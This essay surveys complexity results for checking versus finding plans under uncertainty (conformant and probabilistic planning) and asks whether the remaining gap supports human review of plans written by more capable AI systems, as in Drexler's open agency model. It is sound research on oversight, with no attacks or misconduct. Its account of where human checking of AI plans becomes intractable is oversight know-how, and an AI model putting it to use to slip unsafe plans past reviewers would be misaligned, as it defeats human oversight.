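# Checking plans and finding plans under uncertainty: whether the remaining difference in difficulty supports human review

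## Plans, uncertainty and the two tasks of finding and checking

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a course of action that leads from a given situation to a stated goal. Its two recurring tasks are generation, which means finding a plan that works, and validation, which means deciding whether an existing plan works. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have studied how the computing time for each task grows with the size of the problem.

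These results bear on a proposal for keeping people in charge of AI systems more capable than they are, in which the systems write plans and people approve or reject them. The proposal is attractive to the extent that approving a plan takes much less work than writing one. With full information about the situation, it does, at least for a computer. When a plan's outcome is uncertain, checking the plan becomes intractable in the worst case, and finding one becomes harder still. It is unclear whether the remaining difference in difficulty helps the reviewer, the person who approves or rejects a plan using whatever tools they trust.

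### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem consists of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. Facts are statements that are either true or false, and a state is a complete record of which ones are true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a set of instructions that may branch, meant to reach that goal.

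In *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, Lin, Olz and colleagues work through a small example with three facts and three actions, named only by letters. Suppose the facts are "the battery is charged", "the generator is running" and "the gate is open". Starting the generator requires a charged battery and drains it. Charging the battery requires a running generator. Opening the gate requires both a charged battery and a running generator, and drains the battery again. At the start, the battery is charged, the generator is off and the gate is closed. The goal is to open the gate. The plan "start the generator, charge the battery, open the gate" is valid. Leaving out the charging step makes it invalid, because starting the generator drains the battery and the gate can't be opened without a charged one.

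A description like this stays short even when it covers a huge number of states. Forty true-or-false facts, for example, allow about a trillion states (2^40). Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, call such descriptions propositional and point out that they can be exponentially more compact than a list of states. In the complexity results that matter for human review, difficulty is measured against the length of the compact description.

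### Checking and finding with full information

If the starting state is certain and every action has exactly one result, validating a plan is routine. The validator compares the first action's preconditions with the starting state, updates the facts, does the same for each later action, and then compares the last state with the goal. For a plan of thirty actions over forty facts, this takes a few thousand comparisons at most. The time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists call this polynomial time, and the class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

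Finding a plan can be much harder. With twenty actions to choose from, there are 20^30 sequences of thirty steps, or about 10^39. Good planning programs avoid trying them all, but nobody has a method that is fast on every planning problem. Checking a proposed plan is still quick, so the question "is there a valid plan of at most thirty steps?" belongs to the class NP. These are the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and here the plan is the proof.

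*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the same asymmetry with Sudoku, which is painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a larger example. Someone with a full record of Facebook friendships wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a significantly faster way than trying every group of 300, though checking any one group takes only 44,850 look-ups.

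A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class, so the complete problems are the hardest ones there. Deciding whether a valid plan of limited length exists is NP-complete, a result that Lin and colleagues take from earlier work by Bäckström and Jonsson. The result is about whether a plan exists, not about finding one, because complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions. The distinction matters little because, as Littman and colleagues note, anyone who could answer existence questions could build a plan with a modest number of them, asking at each step whether some valid plan continues in a given way.

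None of this proves that finding plans is slow. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, although most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. Until recently many also assumed that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about making a logical formula true, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that assumption with an algorithm that an AI model discovered. The algorithm is faster than exponential but does not put 3-SAT in P. There also seems to be no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, analysed an algorithm that OpenAI had announced a day earlier for the same purpose and calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

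Completeness is also a worst-case property. Fortnow remarks on the blog Computational Complexity that P and NP could differ while solvers still work well on the problems people care about. The same caution applies to every hardness result about plans.

From the easy check, a reviewer learns only whether the plan reaches the goal. Confirming that no shorter plan would also reach it is much harder, even with full information. A single shorter plan is enough to show that the proposed plan is not the shortest, but as far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short proof that no shorter plan exists.

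### Why the plans have to be short

These results depend on how the limit on plan length is written. In some planning problems the shortest valid plan has exponentially many steps. If the limit is written in binary, twenty digits are enough to allow a million steps, so a permitted plan can be vastly longer than the problem it solves. Lin and colleagues report that the existence question then becomes PSPACE-complete, which most theorists take to be far harder than NP-complete. The NP result holds when the limit is written in unary, where the number five is five strokes, so a permitted plan cannot be longer than the statement of the problem.

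For plans with uncertain outcomes, Littman and colleagues similarly consider only plans of roughly the same size as the description of the domain, because knowing that valid plans exist is of little use if they are all too long to write down.

The restriction to plans of modest size excludes nothing that people could review, since nobody can review a plan that nobody can write down. It also makes the comparison between finding and checking fairer, because both tasks then deal with plans of the same size, and any difference in difficulty must come from something other than the length of the output.

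### Two kinds of uncertainty

If nobody knows whether the battery in the gate example is charged, the three-step plan works from one possible starting state and fails from the other. The failing state is a counterexample, meaning a starting state or course of events that the model allows and in which the plan fails. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions with no counterexample, so it reaches the goal from every starting state and under every outcome that the model allows. The definition doesn't use probabilities, so even a far-fetched counterexample means that a plan is not conformant. With thirty unknown facts there can be more than a billion starting states, and running the plan from each of them is no longer a routine check.

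Uncertainty about the order of events has a similar effect. Backstrom and Nebel (1992), in *On the Computational Complexity of Planning and Story Understanding*, consider sets of events whose order is only partly specified. Ten events with no constraints on their order can happen in 3,628,800 sequences. Deciding whether a given fact holds after a given event in every possible sequence is hard, even when the events are very simple and involve no chance.

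In other models each action has several possible results with known probabilities. Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. Under the plan "dig, dig, build", the moat stands with probability 3/4 after two attempts, so the chance of a castle is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

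Whether this is good enough depends on the success threshold θ, the lowest acceptable probability of reaching the goal. The plan passes at θ = 0.4 and fails at θ = 0.5. In probabilistic settings, researchers usually call validation "plan evaluation", which means checking whether a given plan meets a given threshold under a given model.

Branching can help. A plan that digs at most three times, stops as soon as the moat stands and then builds has a success probability of 0.46875 and needs only 1.75 digs on average. These figures are easy to calculate because the sand-castle model has only four states. In a model with many facts, a plan with n steps whose outcomes are uncertain can unfold in 2^n or more ways, and its probability of success is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways that succeed.

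### The classes above NP

Describing these tasks requires complexity classes beyond P and NP. Most of these classes are easiest to understand in terms of an oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers one kind of question in a single step. The oracle is written as a superscript, so NP^PP is the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine for PP problems.

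| Class | Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| coNP | Every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly | Is this plan the shortest one? A shorter valid plan proves that it is not |
| Σ2P | Is there an x such that for all y a quickly checkable condition holds? | Is there a small set of changes to the model after which no plan is shorter than this one? |
| PP | Are more than half of the possible random outcomes favourable? | Do most ways of assigning true and false to the variables make a formula true? |
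| NP^PP | Is there a guess that passes a PP check? | Can one fix some of the variables so that most assignments of the rest make the formula true? |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation runs | Does a fully known planning problem have a valid plan of any length? |

The formula "a and (b or c)" shows how PP and NP^PP differ. Three of its eight assignments make it true, so the answer to the PP question is "no". The NP^PP question allows a to be set to true first. Three of the four remaining assignments then make the formula true, so the answer is "yes". In planning terms, a is a decision, and b and c are chance events.

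Guessing and checking also describes plan generation in general. Lin and colleagues observe that, for any type of planning, one can decide whether a plan of limited length exists by guessing a plan and then verifying it. Littman and colleagues use the same idea to bound the difficulty of generation. If evaluating a plan belongs to some class C, then deciding whether a good enough short plan exists belongs to NP^C. This is an upper bound, so generation may be easier.

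P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PP. PP lies inside NP^PP, which lies inside PSPACE. Σ2P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) restates Toda's theorem that every problem in this hierarchy reduces to counting the solutions of an NP problem. An oracle that could count these solutions would therefore make Σ2P problems easy, and so would a PP oracle. Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than P. Most theorists believe that they all are, and claims that one planning task is harder than another rest on beliefs of this kind.

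### People as reviewers: the open agency model

Eric Drexler's "open agency model", which he set out in 2023 while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the clearest proposal for having people review AI plans. Drexler contrasts it with a single AI agent that forms plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models respond to a prompt with a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics help to compare the plans and select among them. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules, and independent monitoring informs revisions.

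Drexler's follow-up article *Role Architectures* describes choice as "a human function", which AI supports with evaluation and explanation. The article also calls for limiting the stakes of any single proposal or action, so that an occasional serious mistake does not ruin the whole undertaking.

In the model, plans are written down outside the system that produced them, so reviewers have something to check, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But the model describes roles without limiting how capable the systems that fill them can be. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that the pattern "scales freely to superintelligent-level capabilities in every role", with people still choosing among the plans on the advice of AI systems.

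This claim is supported largely by an analogy with human institutions. Planning teams draw up options, decision-makers choose between them, and spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything. This is a reasonable argument about organisation, but it leaves open how much work choosing takes when the planners are far more capable than the people who choose. A readable plan does not settle that either, because someone can read "Dig, dig, build" without learning how likely it is to succeed.

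The case for human review usually rests on the hope that plans are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Complexity theory supports this for computers when information is complete and plans are short, since validation is then in P and generation is NP-complete. Under uncertainty, validating a conformant plan is coNP-complete and generating one is Σ2P-complete. With probabilities, the corresponding classes are PP and NP^PP. Finding a plan is still harder than checking one under standard assumptions, but a reviewer can no longer check a plan by running it once and looking at the result. The question is how much of the advantage of checking remains when both tasks are hard, and whether a person who has to approve a plan can use it.

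## How hard checking and finding become when outcomes are uncertain

With full information, a validator runs the plan once and checks the final state, but under uncertainty it needs more runs. In the table, π is a plan, s is a starting state and θ is the success threshold.

| What is known | Validation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Does π reach the goal? In P | Is there a π that reaches the goal? NP-complete |
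| Some facts unknown, no probabilities | Does π reach the goal from all s? coNP-complete | Is there a π that reaches the goal from all s? Σ2P-complete |
| The probability of every outcome | Does π reach the goal with probability at least θ? PP-complete | Is there a π that reaches the goal with probability at least θ? NP^PP-complete |

The entries apply to plans that contain no loops and are no longer than roughly the description of the problem.

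### Checking a conformant plan

Validating a conformant plan means answering one question:

for all s: does π reach the goal from s?

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) treats a conformant plan as a single sequence of actions that solves many ordinary planning problems, one for each possible starting state. Checking the plan against one starting state is easy, but the number of starting states can double with each unknown fact.

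Actions with uncertain results fit the same pattern. A fixed sequence of actions can't react to what happens, so an action with two possible results behaves like an action with one result that depends on a hidden fact. Consistent with this, Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, found that uncertain results don't change the complexity in the well-behaved domains they studied.

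A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose nobody knows whether the facts x and y are true, and three actions are available. Action A reaches the goal if x is true, B if x is false and y is true, and C if both are false. Otherwise an action does nothing, and no action changes x or y.

| Starting state | Action that reaches the goal |
|---|---|
| x true, y true | A |
| x true, y false | A |
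| x false, y true | B |
| x false, y false | C |

The plan "A, B, C" works from all four starting states, so it is conformant. It fails without C when both facts are false, without B when only y is true, and without A in the two states where x is true. Each of these states is a counterexample to the corresponding shortened plan, and running that plan once from the state confirms it.

The full plan works because the formula "x, or (not-x and y), or (not-x and not-y)" is a tautology, meaning it is true for all values of x and y. One can build a similar planning problem from any formula made of cases joined by "or", where each case is one or more conditions joined by "and". Each variable becomes an unknown fact, and each case becomes an action that reaches the goal if the case holds. The plan to check carries out each action once. It reaches the goal from a given starting state exactly when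 at least one case holds in that state, so it is conformant exactly when the formula is a tautology.

This translation is quick, and a formula with 50 variables and 200 cases becomes a problem with 50 unknown facts and 200 actions. A fast method for validating conformant plans would therefore also give a fast test for tautologies of this form. Recognising those tautologies is a standard coNP-complete problem, so validation is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Validation is also in coNP, because every invalid plan has a counterexample that a computer can check by running the plan once.

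As far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short proof that a plan has no counterexample. Trying some of the starting states doesn't prove it. A formula with 50 variables can be false under exactly one of about 10^15 assignments, and the corresponding plan then fails from exactly one starting state. Someone who tried a million starting states at random would have about a one in a billion chance of finding that state.

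Eiter and colleagues prove the same result with a mirror image of this construction. They start with a formula whose clauses are joined by "and", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "or". They then define an action that reaches the goal if at least one clause is false. The plan consisting of this single action is conformant exactly when no assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether that is the case is again coNP-complete.

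A plan with only one step can be intractable to check. Eiter and colleagues remark that even a plan with no steps can be, since someone still has to establish that the goal holds in every starting state that the constraints allow. This matters for proposals such as Drexler's open agency model, in which systems carry out a plan in small steps. Small steps may limit the damage from a mistake, but a short plan is not necessarily easy to check. The single action in the proof is hardly a small step in the ordinary sense, though, because its description contains a separate rule for each clause of the formula. The version with A, B and C has simple actions but a longer plan.

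The coNP result also requires that a single run be enough to confirm a counterexample. Eiter and colleagues call a domain "proper" if a computer can tell in polynomial time whether a given set of actions has any legal result in a given state. Domains in STRIPS, the classic planning formalism, are proper, and Eiter and colleagues expect many others to be. Their own planning language also allows rules so intricate that this check is intractable. A plan can then fail by getting stuck, and confirming this requires showing that no legal next state exists. Validation rises one level to Π2P, the class of problems of the form "for all x, is there a y such that a quickly checkable condition holds?" Generation also rises one level, to Σ3P. The planning theorist Hudson Turner pointed out the condition after reading a draft that gave the coNP bound without it.

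### Finding a conformant plan

Generation puts a second quantifier in front of the first:

is there a π such that, for all s, π reaches the goal from s?

In the example with A, B and C, this extra quantifier adds no difficulty. No action does harm, so if doing everything fails, no other plan works. The "bomb in the toilet", a standard test problem in this field, is similar. One of several packages contains a bomb, nobody knows which, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. In the simplest version, the solution is to dunk them all.

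Eiter and colleagues point out that such problems are computationally easy, but that describing them in the usual way, by all the possible states of the world, turns them into conformant planning problems. When they instead described what the planner knows, ordinary planning was enough, and their system solved the problems considerably faster. The way a problem is described can therefore make it look like it belongs to a hard class.

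Search becomes necessary when a choice that helps from one starting state hurts from another. Suppose that x and y are again unknown and that two switches, p and q, are both off. The planner may turn on either or both and must then carry out the action "finish", which is possible only once. This action reaches the goal in three cases: p is on and x is true; p is on, q is off and x is false; or q is on and y is true.

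| Switches turned on | Where the plan fails |
|---|---|
| Neither | From all four starting states |
| p only | Nowhere |
| q only | From the two states where y is false |
| Both | From the state where x and y are both false |

Only one of the four plans is conformant, and it isn't the one that takes the most actions. With 20 switches and 30 unknown facts, there would be about a million plans to choose from, and each could fail from any of about a billion starting states.

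The switches are decisions, and the unknown facts are everything outside the planner's control. The standard Σ2P-complete problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes a formula true for all values of the unknown facts. Eiter and colleagues translate this problem into planning much as in the example, with one action for each decision and a goal that depends on the formula, so a fast planner would also solve it quickly. Conformant planning is also no harder than Σ2P, because a computer could guess a plan and check it with a coNP oracle.

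*Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming* describes software that works in this way. One program guesses candidate plans for the bomb problem. A second searches for a course of events in which a candidate plan leaves the bomb armed. If it finds none, the plan is conformant.

Several groups arrived at the Σ2P result around 2000. According to Eiter and colleagues, Chitta Baral, Vladik Kreinovich and Raul Trejo proved it for plans of polynomial length in a simple language where only the starting state is uncertain. Turner (2002) described domains by formulas of ordinary logic and obtained Σ3P in general and Σ2P for proper domains, with hardness even for one-step plans. Eiter and colleagues found the same levels for their own language. For proper domains and plans of a fixed length, their table lists NP for finding a plan that could work with luck,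 coNP for checking that a plan always works, and Σ2P for finding one that always works.

Later papers credit the result to different people, though nobody seems to dispute the result itself. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) credits Turner, while *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) credits Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo.

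Eiter and colleagues' Σ2P result for the fixed length in the table depends on allowing several actions at once, as when someone turns on any combination of switches in a single step. With one action at a time and a constant number of steps, there are only polynomially many plans, and they show that finding one is then only slightly harder than NP. If the length may grow with the size of the problem, one action at a time is enough for Σ2P.

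Behnke and Steinmetz study Stackelberg planning, which gives a more intuitive picture of the two quantifiers. A "leader" acts first, then a "follower" tries to reach a goal, and the leader's aim is to maximize the follower's cost. When plans have polynomial length, deciding whether the leader has a good enough plan is Σ2P-complete. In the proof, the leader chooses the values of some variables, and the follower then looks for values of the rest that make a formula false. Conformant planning can be read as the same game, in which an opponent sees the plan and then chooses the unknown facts.

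They also conclude that any efficient translation of such problems into ordinary planning makes some plans exponentially longer, unless NP equals Σ2P, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Such problems can be expected to be hard because they combine "there is" with "for all", a combination that also appears outside planning. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties*, show that finding a conformant plan is closely related to checking certain properties that compare several runs of a computer system, such as rules about which information may leak.

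The difficulty depends largely on how much is unknown. De Haan, Kronegger and Pfandler (2015), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT for Planning*, write out one copy of an ordinary planning problem for each possible starting state and require all the copies to use the same actions. This produces one long logical formula, which a program for NP problems can try to solve. Ten unknown true-or-false facts require 1,024 copies, which is manageable, but 30 require more than a billion. The Σ2P result applies to problems in which the number of unknown facts can grow with the rest of the problem.

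### Evaluating a plan with known probabilities

Another rule in the sand-castle example is that a failed attempt to build behind a moat destroys the moat half the time. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013), a 1997 conference paper that later went online, states this rule most clearly. Building behind a moat therefore has three possible results: a castle (1/2), no change (1/4) and a collapsed moat (1/4). Without a moat, the chance of a castle is still 1/4. The plan stops as soon as the castle stands.

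The first step of the plan "dig, build, build" produces a moat with probability 1/2. The first build step then produces a castle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.375. It leaves a moat without a castle with probability 0.125 and neither with probability 0.5. The second build step adds 0.125 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.1875, which brings the total probability of a castle to 0.5625.

There are two actions, so there are eight plans with three steps:

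| Plan | Probability of a castle | Successful paths out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| dig, dig, dig | 0 | 0 |
| build, dig, dig | 0.25 | 16 |
| dig, build, dig | 0.375 | 24 |
| dig, dig, build | 0.4375 | 28 |
| build, build, dig | 0.4375 | 28 |
| build, dig, build | 0.53125 | 34 |
| dig, build, build | 0.5625 | 36 |
| build, build, build | 0.578125 | 37 |

The best plan ignores the moat, which is hard to guess from the rules. At θ = 0.5 three of the eight plans pass, at θ = 0.57 only one does, and at θ = 0.6 none does. Letting the plan depend on whether there is a moat doesn't help, since even then no plan with at most three actions does better than 0.578125.

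The last column of the table shows why plan evaluation belongs to PP. All the probabilities in the sand-castle rules are multiples of 1/4, so we can split each step into four equally likely branches. Three steps give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely paths. Evaluating the plan means counting how many of these paths succeed, and if a path reaches the castle early, all its continuations count as successes. Littman and colleagues do the same for any domain and any plan without loops. If each probability can be written with b binary digits and the plan has h steps, there are 2^(b×h) equally likely paths.

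A problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of the outcomes are favourable, but the threshold θ usually isn't one half. Littman and colleagues correct for this by adding dummy paths that always succeed or always fail. At θ = 0.57, a plan passes if at least 37 of its 64 paths succeed. Adding nine paths that always fail brings the total to 73, so the best plan, with 37 successes, still has a majority, and the runner-up, with 36, falls one short.

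Plan evaluation is as hard as any problem in PP. Goldsmith and colleagues prove this by reducing MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether most assignments make a logical formula true, to plan evaluation. Their proof uses a domain with a single action, which the plan carries out twice. The first time, the action picks one of the 2^n assignments to the formula's n variables at random. The second time, it leads to the goal if the chosen assignment makes the formula true and to a dead end if it doesn't. The plan's probability of success is therefore the share of assignments that make the formula true. For "a and (b or c)", three of the eight assignments do, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.375, which is below the threshold if θ = 0.5.

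The journal version by Littman and colleagues does this in one step. An action called "evaluate" sets all the variables at random, then works out which clauses are true and whether the whole formula is true. As with conformant plans, a one-step plan can be as hard to check as any other. The earlier paper requires a probability of at least θ and the later one a probability greater than θ, but the complexity class is PP in both.

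One failing path is enough to show that a plan is not conformant, but it proves very little when the threshold is below 1. The best sand-castle plan, for example, fails on 27 of 64 paths and still passes at θ = 0.57. A list of failures would need 28 paths to show that "dig, build, build" doesn't pass. For a thirty-step plan with the same share of failures, the list would contain about 5 × 10^17 paths. Nobody knows a general way to replace such a list, or a list of successful paths showing that a plan passes, with a short proof.

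The answer also depends on exact probabilities. "Build, build, build" succeeds on one more path out of 64 than "dig, build, build". For plans with n steps, always building succeeds on one more path out of 4^n than digging once and then building. With ten steps, the difference is less than one in a million, and a threshold can fall between the two plans' success probabilities. Much of the difficulty of PP comes from close calls like this. A reviewer who only needs to tell a plan with a 90% chance of success from one with a 50% chance has an easier task than the one the theorem describes.

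### Finding a plan that is good enough

Finding a good enough plan involves making decisions and then counting the chance outcomes in which they succeed. Littman and colleagues introduced a logical problem with this structure, called E-MAJSAT, for "exists MAJSAT". The input is a number k and a formula with n variables. The question is whether some choice of values for the first k variables makes the formula true under most assignments to the others.

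If the planner chooses all the variables, the problem is the NP-complete question of whether any assignment makes the formula true. If the planner chooses none, it is MAJSAT. If the planner chooses k of the n variables and the rest are random, the problem combines a search through 2^k choices with a count over 2^(n−k) random assignments for each choice.

In the formula "a and (b or c)" with k = 1, the planner chooses only the value of a. Littman and colleagues turn this into a planning problem by adding an action "set a", and the action "evaluate" now randomises only b and c. The plan "evaluate" never succeeds because a stays false. The plan "set a, evaluate" succeeds with probability 3/4, so a good enough plan exists at θ = 0.5.

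In general, there is one "set" action for each of the first k variables. A fact called "done" becomes true when the evaluation takes place, and after that no action can reach the goal. Without this fact, a plan could keep drawing new random assignments until one worked. A good enough plan exists exactly when the answer to the E-MAJSAT question is "yes", so finding plans is at least as hard as E-MAJSAT.

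Littman and colleagues must still show that E-MAJSAT is as hard as everything else in NP^PP. They rely on Jacobo Torán's earlier observation that every NP^PP computation can take the form of guessing a string of bits, writing down one formula that depends on the guess, and asking a single MAJSAT question about that formula. They use a standard technique for turning computations into logic to merge all the possible formulas into one, whose first k variables are the guessed bits. Some choice of values for these variables gives a majority exactly when some guess makes the original computation answer "yes".

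The conference version already stated that plan existence is NP^PP-complete, but for the proof of hardness Goldsmith and colleagues referred to techniques from an earlier paper. Both versions give the same one-line argument for the upper bound, in which a computer guesses a plan of modest size in polynomial time and has a PP oracle evaluate it.

The results are fairly robust to changes in the set-up, and cover both fixed sequences of actions and branching plans without loops. Littman and colleagues note that their proofs do not depend on whether the person or system carrying out the plan can see the full state of the world. Judging plans by their expected payoff instead of by a goal also does little to make the problem easier, because it can be turned back into one about reaching a goal. This is done by rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and adding an artificial goal state that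 each step reaches with a probability proportional to its payoff.

The compact description affects how hard checking is. If all the states of a domain are listed one by one instead, evaluating a plan without loops takes polynomial time in the length of the list. The sand-castle domain is small enough to list this way. A checker tracks only three probabilities from step to step: that the castle stands, that there is a moat but no castle, and that there is neither. A thirty-step plan takes at most a few hundred additions and multiplications. In a domain with forty facts, the same method could require a trillion probabilities at every step, because each combination of facts may need its own.

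Littman and colleagues were also cautiously optimistic about typical cases. They mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, and they hoped that the heuristics that work for NP would also work for PP. But results on random problems may be weak evidence about plans that a capable system has written for a purpose.

In the worst case, lengthening a plan increases both the number of possible outcomes and the number of alternative plans. With the two sand-castle actions and n steps, there are 2^n plans, each with 4^n equally likely paths. Ten steps give 1,024 plans and about a million paths per plan. Thirty steps give about a billion plans. Checking one of them by listing every path means listing about 10^18 paths, and comparing all the plans this way means listing about 10^27.

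## What the remaining gap consists of and where it disappears

In the sand-castle example, finding the best plan means repeating the same check for every candidate. In planning generally, too, finding a plan usually adds only a search over the candidates to the work of checking each one.

### One extra "there is"

Goldsmith and colleagues summarize their results in a rule that sharpens the guess-and-check bound. If checking plans is complete for a class C, finding them is typically complete for NP^C. C is P with full information, coNP for conformant plans, and PP with known probabilities. NP^P equals NP because checking takes only polynomial time in that case, and NP^coNP equals Σ2P.

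In each case, finding a plan puts the words "there is a π" in front of the check. These words account for the whole residual gap, the difference in difficulty that remains when checking is itself intractable. Suppose an oracle could validate any conformant plan in a single step. In the example with 20 switches and 30 unknown facts, the planner would no longer have to run each plan from about a billion starting states, but it would still have about a million plans to ask about, or about a trillion with 40 switches. The planner would be left with an ordinary guess-and-check search, like the one planners face with full information.

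A reviewer who receives a finished plan avoids this search but still has to do the check, which takes as much work as before. Checking a conformant plan is as hard as finding a short plan with complete information, in the sense that a fast way to do the first would give a fast way to do the second, because reversing the answers of a coNP oracle gives an NP oracle.

The rule includes the word "typically" because guessing and checking gives only an upper bound, and hardness requires a separate proof each time. For conformant plans with a constant number of steps and one action at a time, a planner can check every candidate. Eiter and colleagues place finding such plans in D^P, the class of questions that combine one NP question with one coNP question. The coNP question is whether any of the few candidates works. The NP question is only whether the domain allows any starting state, so very little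 of the gap remains.

### What nobody has proved

With full information, finding a plan is harder than checking one if and only if P ≠ NP. For conformant plans, finding is harder than checking if and only if NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption.

Suppose coNP equals Σ2P, so there is no gap. NP lies inside Σ2P, so every NP problem is also in coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" then puts every coNP problem in NP, so NP equals coNP.

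Now suppose instead that NP equals coNP. Whether a plan is conformant is a coNP question, so under this assumption it is also an NP question, and every valid plan has a short proof of its validity. A planner can guess the plan and the proof together:

are there a π and a p such that p proves that π reaches the goal from all s?

Checking p is quick, so finding a conformant plan is in NP, which by assumption equals coNP, the class of the checking problem. Because finding a plan is Σ2P-complete, every other problem in Σ2P is then in NP too.

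This leaves three possibilities, none of which anyone has ruled out:

| If | Checking a conformant plan | Finding a conformant plan |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Easy | Easy |
| P ≠ NP, but NP = coNP | Hard | Equally hard |
| NP ≠ coNP | Hard | Harder in the worst case |

In the middle row, there is no gap between checking and finding plans, although both are still intractable. This would help reviewers, because a sufficiently capable planner could attach a short proof to every valid plan, and the reviewer would only have to check the proof. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how easy review is.

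Most theorists believe that the last row is correct. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives P ≠ NP a 96% chance. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and he raised it after they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anyone who shares his estimate should give NP ≠ coNP a chance of at most 96%, because NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP but may not follow from it.

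Experts also disagree about how soon an answer might come. On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, while Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would rule out only the first row of the table.

Nobody has proved that PP and NP^PP differ either. If they were equal, Toda's theorem would place the entire polynomial hierarchy inside PP, which nobody has shown. This is a reason to doubt that they are equal, but not a proof. Even if P = NP, plan evaluation might not be easy, because PP could still be larger than P.

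A general argument that an extra "there is" always adds difficulty can't work. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, restates the standard observation that some oracles make P and NP equal and others make them differ, so techniques that work equally well with every oracle can't settle whether P equals NP. An oracle for PSPACE problems makes P and NP equal, and this case arises in planning once plans may contain loops.

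### Where the gap closes

The table gives results for several kinds of plans. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the counterparts of NP and PSPACE with exponential instead of polynomial limits on time and memory. All entries are completeness results except "in Π2P", which is only an upper bound, and "undecidable", which means that no program can always give the right answer.

| Kind of plan | Checking | Finding | Gap |
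|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities, no loops | PP | NP^PP | One "there is" |
| Known probabilities, loops allowed | PSPACE | PSPACE | None |
| Partially ordered, best order counts | NP^PP | NP^PP | None |
| Partially ordered, average counts | PP | NP^PP | One "there is" |
| Partially ordered, worst order counts | coNP^PP | NP^PP | Neither known to be easier |
| Hierarchical, full information | NP | NP | None |
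| Knowledge-based program of limited size, loops allowed | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | None |
| Knowledge-based program of limited size, no loops | in Π2P | Σ3P | One "there is" |
| Conformant, length limit in binary | coNP | NEXPTIME | Wider |
| Conformant, no length limit | coNP | EXPSPACE | Wider |
| Known probabilities, fixed sequence, no length limit | PP | Undecidable | Wider |

In the last three rows, the checking column measures difficulty relative to the length of both the problem and the plan, and the plan can be enormously long.

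The loop "build until the castle stands" is a short plan, and it is easy to see that it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Most loops are harder to judge. In a domain with forty facts, a loop can pass through about a trillion states before it reaches the goal or repeats a state.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove hardness with a domain that has a single action and no randomness. Each use of the action advances a simulated computer by one step, and the goal is for this computer to output "yes". The only plan worth considering is to repeat the action, so a valid plan exists exactly when this one is valid. Finding a plan is also no harder than PSPACE in general, because an algorithm can try all the short plans one after another and reuse the same memory for each. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory.

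The restriction to plans that people can write down doesn't exclude this case, since a plan with a loop can fit on one line.

A partially ordered plan leaves the order of some steps open. Goldsmith and colleagues give a sand-castle plan that starts with two digs, continues with another dig and a build in either order, and ends with a build. The chance of a castle is 0.671875 if the middle build comes before the dig and 0.65625 if it comes after, an average of about 0.664. With a threshold of θ = 0.66, the plan passes if judged by its best order or by the average, and fails if judged by its worst order.

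Two orders are easy to compare, but a plan can allow far too many to list. If a plan is judged by its best order, the reviewer has to search for an order that is good enough, which makes checking NP^PP-complete. Finding a plan also means finding an order, but a computer can guess both at once, so finding is NP^PP-complete too. The gap closes because the planner has left part of the search to the reviewer. If the reviewer insists on a definite order, checking drops back to PP.

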